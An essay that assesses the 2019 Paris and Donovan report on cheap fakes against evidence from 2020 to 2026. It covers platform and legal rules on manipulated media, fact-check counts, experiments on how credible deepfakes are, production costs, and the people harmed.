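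Twitter first applied its manipulated media label to a cheap fake. On 7 March 2020 Dan Scavino, the White House social media director, posted a clip of Biden saying "We can only re-elect Donald Trump", and Trump retweeted it. The clip ended mid-sentence. According to NDTV's *Twitter applies its new manipulated media label to video retweeted by Trump*, Biden went on to say "if in fact we get engaged in this circular firing squad here", and called for a positive campaign. Facebook's AI test could not have covered the clip, because every word was Biden's, in the order he said it. Sherman (2020) called it deceptively edited in a fact-check for PolitiFact, *Video shared by Trump omits full context of Biden's comments*.

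### The Oversight Board and the rules since

Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta in 2021, kept its rule for four years. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, challenged the rule. In October 2022, Biden put an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest, where she showed him to place it, and kissed her cheek. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a version of the footage that looped the moment of contact so that he seemed to be groping her, with a caption calling him a paedophile.

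The Board's decision, *Altered Video of President Biden* (February 2024), upheld Meta's choice to leave the post up. The video did not break Meta's rule, because the editor had not used AI and the video did not show Biden saying anything he had not said. But the Board called the rule "incoherent" and criticised Meta for focusing on how people make content instead of on the harm it does. It recommended extending the rule to audio and to content that shows people doing things they did not do, regardless of how the content was made. It also recommended that Meta label manipulated media that broke no other rule instead of removing it.

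Meta accepted most of this. In April 2024 Bickert announced that the company would label more AI content and, from July, stop removing videos that broke only the old rule. Meta could add a more prominent label to any digitally created or altered media, including a slowed video of a politician, if it posed a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. The change brought Meta closer to the report by covering simple edits as well as AI, but it also softened the company's response to non-sexual deepfakes.

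In January 2025 Meta announced it was ending its fact-checking programme in the United States and replacing it with notes written by users. American users therefore lost the safeguard that Bickert had offered Congress for videos like the one of Pelosi.

X, formerly Twitter, still has a broad written rule against misleading media. By April 2023, Twitter's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) also covered "out-of-context media", which extended it to re-contextualizing. The company later merged the policy into a longer one and told California's attorney general, in X's *California Terms of Service Report*, that it had not changed the language. X's *Authenticity* (2025), the current policy, prohibits unaltered media presented with a false source, location, time or identity if this could cause widespread confusion or serious harm. It allows X to do nothing when the company cannot reliably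 tell whether the media is misleading.

X's newer penalty is narrower than its general policy. In March 2026 the company said it would suspend creators from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days if they posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI (Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026)). The penalty doesn't cover creators who pass off footage from an old war as new, though X's general policy still prohibits this. 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage* (2026) notes that recycled footage has circulated in every new conflict for years.

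### Laws in the United States and the European Union

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025, making it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including "digital forgeries". The definition covers images made with machine learning, other software or "any other computer-generated or technological means", if a reasonable person could not tell them from authentic ones. It therefore includes sexual face swaps made by hand in Photoshop as well as those made by AI. For forgeries of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not apply to slowed-down videos of speeches or to face swaps that are not intimate.

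The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, defines a "deep fake" as AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic (Taylor Wessing, *The EU's high stakes bet on taming deepfakes*). Under Article 50, anyone who uses AI to make such content must disclose that they did, though lighter disclosure is enough for evident satire, art or fiction. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, two weeks after the European Commission published its final guidelines (DLA Piper, 2026). A voluntary code of practice on labelling had appeared in June (eWeek, *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*, 2026).

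Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires a label on a political face swap but not on a video slowed with ordinary software. However, the Act does not treat people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as "deployers", so the duty may not cover someone like the anonymous hobbyist who made the first deepfakes. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026) points out that the Commission's draft guidelines applied the duty even where the maker did not intend to deceive. The European Broadcasting Union and commercial media groups objected that this would put labels on large amounts of trustworthy journalism (EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026)).

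Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to the report's approach. Article 35 lists steps that the largest platforms can take against systemic risks, including prominently marking "generated or manipulated" media that falsely appears authentic. The article does not mention AI, so a platform could also mark a slowed video.

In 2026 the EU also banned "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported the ban in May, and the European Commission's notice *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026) announced its start. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Because it is part of the AI Act, it applies only to AI systems. Unlike the American law, which covers the publication of such images, it covers the tools used to make them.

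| Rule | Trigger | Slowed video of a politician | AI face swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2020 | AI and invented speech | Stays up; fact-checkers can rate it | Removal if it invents speech |
| Twitter, 2020 | Deceptive alteration with any tool | Label; removal if serious harm is likely | Same as for the slowed video |
| Meta, from 2024 | AI for ordinary labels; high risk of deception for prominent ones | Prominent label possible | Label |
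| X, 2025 | Deception and likely confusion or harm | Within the rule | Within the rule |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Intimate content without consent | Outside the law | Crime and 48-hour removal if intimate |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI and false appearance of authenticity | Outside the duty | Disclosure, except for personal use |
| EU nudification ban | AI tools for fake nudes | Outside the ban | Ban on the tool if sexual |

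### "Cheap fake" in the laboratory and the White House

Computer scientists adopted the term in 2021, when a multimedia conference of the Association for Computing Machinery held a "Grand Challenge on Detecting Cheapfakes". The organisers used Paris and Donovan's broad definition but concentrated on news photographs with misleading captions. Entrants had to write a program that decided whether two captions for the same photograph gave conflicting accounts of the same part of the image. Later rounds added a harder task, in which the program had to judge whether a single caption was true or false.

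Because a false caption leaves no trace in the image, the programs had to detect the deception from how the words related to the picture. When two captions conflict, at least one is probably wrong, but someone still has to find out which. A new false caption may also have no other caption to compare it with.

The political use of the term was more contentious. In June 2024 Republican accounts and conservative media circulated clips in which President Biden, then 81, looked confused. In one, from the G7 summit in Italy, he seemed to wander away from the other leaders. A wider shot showed him greeting a parachutist outside the cropped frame. In another, from a fundraiser in Los Angeles, he stood still on stage until Barack Obama took his arm and led him off. On 17 June the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, called such videos "cheap fakes" made in bad faith.

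Her defenders pointed to the crop and said that Biden had simply paused at the fundraiser to take in the applause. Critics replied that much of the footage was unaltered, and that the White House was using a technical-sounding label to tell voters not to believe what they saw. Their case grew stronger after Biden's halting performance in the debate of 27 June. George Clooney, who had co-hosted the fundraiser, wrote in The New York Times in July that the Biden he met there was the same man viewers had seen in the debate. Biden left the race on 21 July.

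Both sides had a point, because the clips differed. The G7 crop fits the report's definition of a cheap fake, since it removed the detail that explained Biden's movements. The fundraiser clip would fit only if the claim that he froze was false, which was disputed. When someone alleges that a clip is a deepfake, an examiner can at least check the file for evidence. But an official who calls a clip a cheap fake can concede that every frame is real and still dismiss it, which makes the label a convenient way to benefit from the liar's dividend.

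### Rules about AI or rules about deception

The 2024 dispute strengthens the case for limiting rules to AI. A moderator can try to determine whether someone used AI to make a file without deciding whose account of an event is fair. Cropping, slow motion and selective quotation are also ordinary tools of news, sport, satire and campaign advertising, so a ban on misleading edits would require a company or an official to judge many legitimate ones. Bucshon's worry about who decides would apply to each judgment.

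The use of AI has become a less clear trigger for rules since 2020, though, because phones and editing programs now include AI features that people use for routine corrections. In 2024 photographers complained that Meta had put "Made with AI" labels on real photographs after minor retouching, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info". The European broadcasters' complaint is similar. A rule that covers only AI can thus require a label on a real photograph while exempting the Pelosi video, and it gives careful deceivers a reason to use older tools. This is the report's case for broader rules, and the Oversight Board reached much the same conclusion.

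The TAKE IT DOWN Act suggests that a broad rule can work if it depends on facts that are reasonably easy to establish. A victim can say that an image is intimate, that it shows her and that she did not consent, without anyone needing to know what software made it. Misleading political clips have no equivalent test, so labeling them is safer than removing them, because a mistaken label does less damage than a mistaken deletion. Donovan's proposal to review posts that suddenly spread far beyond their usual audience has the advantage that a platform can measure how fast a clip is spreading before anyone has decided whether it is fake.

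## How the report's claims have held up, 2020 to 2026

Facebook's 2020 rule targeted AI fakes, but Paris and Donovan expected most deception to keep using simpler methods. Researchers have since collected enough evidence to check that expectation and what the report implied about how convincing deepfakes are, who can make them and whom they harm.

### How common cheap fakes are

Deepfakes did not flood the 2020 US presidential campaign, although many people had feared they would. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall this in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024). For example, the clip of Joe Biden that Twitter labelled as manipulated in March 2020 was made with ordinary video editing.

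The best count covering that period is *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a survey led by Google researchers. Human raters reviewed 135,838 fact checks in English and recorded whether each false claim depended on an image, video or sound recording. In recent years, about 80% did. For images, the raters also recorded what made them misleading. In every period with enough data, the most common method was presenting an image in a false context, which Paris and Donovan call re-contextualizing. Altering the image itself was the least common. AI images were a tiny share of these alterations until early 2023, but by November 2023, when the data end, they were nearly as common as ordinary photo edits. The raters did not classify videos in this detail, although videos were more common than images in fact checks from 2022.

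Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 uses of AI in WIRED magazine's database of 2024 elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. According to *Generative Propaganda* (2025), influencers and political consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because hidden attacks carry legal and reputational risks. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the News Literacy Project's count of misinformation about the 2024 US election, in which cheap fakes outnumbered AI content seven to one.

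AI's share has grown since then. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) surveys its member fact-checkers every month, according to an interview with the EESC, an EU advisory body. AI featured in 12% of the members' articles in October 2025 (NewsMeter, *OSINT Pulse*, 2025) and in a record 16% that December (EDMO, 2026). The share was 15% in June 2026 (EDMO, *Monthly Report no. 1*, 2026) and 15% again in September, or 235 of 1,525 articles (EDMO, *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance*, 2026).

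Other counts are higher. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, studied the output of the British charity Full Fact from January 2025 to March 2026. AI was a confirmed or suspected factor in 24% of its fact checks, compared with 8% a year earlier. Of the 112 articles in the study, 33 described AI involvement as certain and another 13 as almost certain. Counting only those 46 would lower the share to about 10%. ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) found AI in 34% of claims from around the world in April 2026 (291 of 867), but describes the claims only as a sample.

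Many fact checks cover statements with no picture or recording, so not all of the remaining claims are cheap fakes. If 80% of the European articles concerned media, as in the *AMMeBa* survey, AI would account for about 19% of the media fakes in September.

Fact-checkers also do not choose claims at random. Full Fact looks for claims that are spreading widely, could hurt people or would teach readers something, and it rarely publishes an investigation that ends without a clear answer. Suppose fact-checkers are *w* times as likely to write about an AI fake as about any other falsehood. If AI's share of their articles is *s*, its true share *p* follows from

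$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{w}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}$$

With EDMO's 15% and *w* = 2, the true share is about 8%. With *w* = 0.5, it is about 26%.

Dufour and colleagues may have overestimated or underestimated how common AI fakes were. They calculated how many separate fact checks each image received, which they called the "Hype Index". The index rose sharply for AI images in early 2023, around the time of the fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, then fell back to about the level of other edited images. Novelty had inflated the attention AI fakes got, though the researchers removed duplicates before calculating how common each type was. But their raters recorded an image as AI only if the fact check identified it as AI, so they could have missed convincing fakes. That problem has probably grown, since Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that the visible glitches fact-checkers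 rely on are becoming rarer.

The evidence supports Paris and Donovan on false stories in public debate, where most fact-checked claims still do not involve AI. That majority was large in 2024 and is smaller now, though fact checks cannot show how much it has shrunk. Counting fact checks also gives every fake the same weight, regardless of how many people saw it.

### Whether deepfakes deceive more people

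Rare fakes could still do more damage than common ones if people believed them more readily. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested whether people do in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, first released in 2021. They showed simulated news feeds to 5,750 Americans. Some participants saw a deepfake video of an invented political scandal, and others got the same scandal as audio or text. The video convinced nearly half of its viewers, and the audio and text versions convinced about the same share.

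In *You Won't Believe What They Just Said!* (2022), Michael Hameleers, Toni van der Meer and Tom Dobber reported a similar result from an experiment with 1,244 participants in the Netherlands. People found a deepfake of a politician less credible than genuine footage on the same topic, and it persuaded them no more than a written version of the falsehood did. Neither experiment compared a deepfake with a slowed or falsely captioned video, which would be the most direct test of the 2019 report. Still, if a deepfake is no more persuasive than text, it is hard to see why it would be much more persuasive than those simpler fakes.

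Kapoor and Narayanan attribute such results to demand for misinformation. They argue that people mostly accept political falsehoods that fit what they already think, and a crude fake is good enough for that audience. A better fake would not persuade people on the other side, who have reasons to reject the story anyway. The political scientist Daniel Schiff saw something similar in the 2024 US campaign, telling PolitiFact in *Not the AI election* that deepfakes seemed quite effective at stirring up "partisan animus" and reinforcing false ideas about candidates.

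Both experiments used the deepfakes of their time, and people find current ones harder to spot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies in which people often did no better than chance at identifying deepfakes. In one, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Fakes that combined video, sound and text were easier to spot than those with sound alone. Fact-checkers also struggle with audio, partly because a clip may come from a skilled human impersonator.

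People can fail to notice that a video is synthetic and still not believe its message. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that 66 of their 112 AI-related items had little or no potential to cause specific harm, 24 of them because too few people believed the claim. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of AI security threats, cites a study of 27,000 people in 27 countries who found AI-generated fake news more believable and were more willing to share it. This suggests that AI can make the story more convincing as well as the images.

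The argument from demand does not cover fraud, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. In January 2024 criminals used AI-generated participants in a video conference to steal $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. This kind of fraud can't rely on the victim's political loyalties, so the faces and voices must be convincing, and a clip with a false caption would have been useless. The claim that sophistication adds little therefore holds for political persuasion, at least with the deepfakes of the early 2020s, but not for impersonation.

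### What a convincing fake costs

Paris and Donovan ranked machine-generated performances and voices as the least accessible fakes in 2019, when making one meant training software on recordings of the target. In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) distinguish this older approach from what they call open-world generation, which uses large, general-purpose models. The developers of these models have already done most of the training, so a user can imitate a new person with far less work.

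Prices fell accordingly, and by 2024 anyone online could produce a realistic face with a free image generator. In January 2024, a robocall imitating Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The New Orleans street magician who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and $1, PolitiFact reported. The maker of a fabricated video news broadcast that circulated before Bangladesh's 2024 election used a service that offers AI presenters for as little as $24 a month, according to a Financial Times report cited in Ingram's *AI-generated deepfakes are not the problem*.

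Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2024 that this made little difference. They estimated that each of the 39 deceptive election fakes would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, using Photoshop experts, video editors or voice actors. That is a good argument about a single fake for a national election, but it is weaker when someone wants thousands of fakes.

The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, documented such a case in November 2026. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that posted 3,201 videos between 7 August and 4 November, mostly about Canada and its trade war with the United States. People played them 22.1 million times. The network grew from three active accounts and two videos a day to 157 accounts and 108 videos a day. Even at $100 each, making the videos by hand would have cost about $320,000.

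Many of the videos reused other people's footage. In June an American creator, Ashley Hetherington, posted a TikTok about dating as a Christian woman. In October an Instagram account called Raven took the first 21 seconds, added an AI voice talking about Canadian job losses and tariffs, and used AI to redraw her lips to match. The clip played forwards and backwards repeatedly to fill 200 seconds. Steel compared the pixels with the original and found that little of the picture had changed. On a scale where 1 means identical, her hair scored 0.90, her eyes 0.84 and her mouth 0.61. Another account used one clip of the creator Andrei Jikh for six scripts in eight days. In one he appears to say that Canada's economy is collapsing, and in another that the country is building a future beyond the United States.

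These videos use synthetic voices and performances, techniques at the far left of the 2019 spectrum. But an unknown group could produce a hundred a day, which puts them much nearer the right in terms of access. They also use cheap-fake methods from the right end, because most of each picture is genuine footage that someone has looped and given a false meaning. The spectrum combines technique and access on one axis, so it has no place for a fake that is both technically advanced and easy to make. Gazis and colleagues likewise find the line between deepfakes and other edited media increasingly blurred.

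The old footage also exposed the network, because investigators could compare Raven's video with Hetherington's, as others had done with the slowed Pelosi clip and its original. By contrast, Steel found that TikTok's automatic labelling caught only 4% of the videos that reused footage of real people, and the accounts never disclosed that they had used AI. All the accounts were still active on 11 November. Two days later, TikTok announced that it had taken down accounts linked to the network, according to CTV News' *TikTok says it has taken down deepfake videos spreading trade falsehoods* (2026).

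Kapoor and Narayanan consider distribution, rather than production, the main bottleneck, and the average video in the network had only about 6,900 plays. But one invented story, about a 48-hour ultimatum from Trump, accounted for 5.1 million plays. An operator who can make a hundred videos a day can still reach a large audience if most of them fail. Steel concludes that the network was almost certainly run from outside North America, so its operators had less to fear from the lawsuits and lost reputations that restrain domestic consultants. Nobody has shown what the network was for, or that it changed any viewer's mind.

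Paris and Donovan ranked deepfakes as the least accessible technique, which was fair in 2019 but no longer holds. A false caption is still the easiest fake to make, but technical difficulty no longer stops many people from making deepfakes.

### Who gets hurt

Paris and Donovan expected the harm to fall mainly on people with little power, especially women, people of colour and LGBTQ people. In her 2021 follow-up, *Configuring Fakes*, Paris linked the more than 200 fakes she had collected, some made with AI and some without, to harassment, loss of privacy and the silencing of the people they depicted. The study compares selected cases, so it can show how fakes hurt people but not how often.

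In 2019 the security company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96% of them as pornographic. On the leading deepfake pornography sites, all the people depicted were women. Makers then mostly used actresses and singers, of whom there was plenty of footage. Cheaper tools have since extended the same abuse to people who aren't famous. In a 2025 survey of young Americans by Thorn, a child protection charity, about one in eight said they knew someone who had been the target of a deepfake nude, and about one in seventeen said they had been targeted themselves.

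The largest recent figure is for Grok, X's chatbot, which has millions of users. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated these totals from a sample of 20,000 images.

Almost no sexual deepfakes show up in fact checks. Fact-checkers look for false claims in public debate, and a fake nude of a schoolgirl shared among her classmates makes no public claim. Politics accounted for 71 of the 112 items that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied. Of the potential consequences they counted, 39 could affect large parts of society, ten could affect members of particular groups, such as Jews, Muslims and trans people, and one could affect a specific individual. A collection of sexual deepfakes would probably reverse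 that order. The finding that cheap fakes are more common than deepfakes therefore applies to public misinformation. It may well be false for sexual images, where AI has replaced hours of work in Photoshop.

The evidence on sexual deepfakes strongly supports Paris and Donovan's view that commentators who worried mainly about elections overlooked the people already being hurt. The evidence on victims' race and sexuality is less complete, because the main counts sort victims by sex and age.

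Deepfakes can also hurt people who never appear in one, if they help the powerful deny genuine recordings. *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, tested whether such denials work, using five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real misconduct by politicians, and some then read a made-up response in which the politician dismissed the story as fake. This denial won back more support than silence or an apology did when participants had read about the misconduct, but it had little effect when they had seen it on video.

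That result weakens the claim that deepfakes have already made video worthless as evidence. It also gives some support to the philosopher Regina Rini's view that recordings keep people honest, because politicians had more trouble denying a video than an article. But the experiments took place before convincing video generators were widely available, and viewers who have since made such videos on their own phones may be quicker to accept a denial. Some viewers already tended to doubt real videos. When Barari, Lucas and Munger asked people to tell real political videos from deepfakes, partisanship had a large effect on their accuracy with real videos but almost none with fakes.
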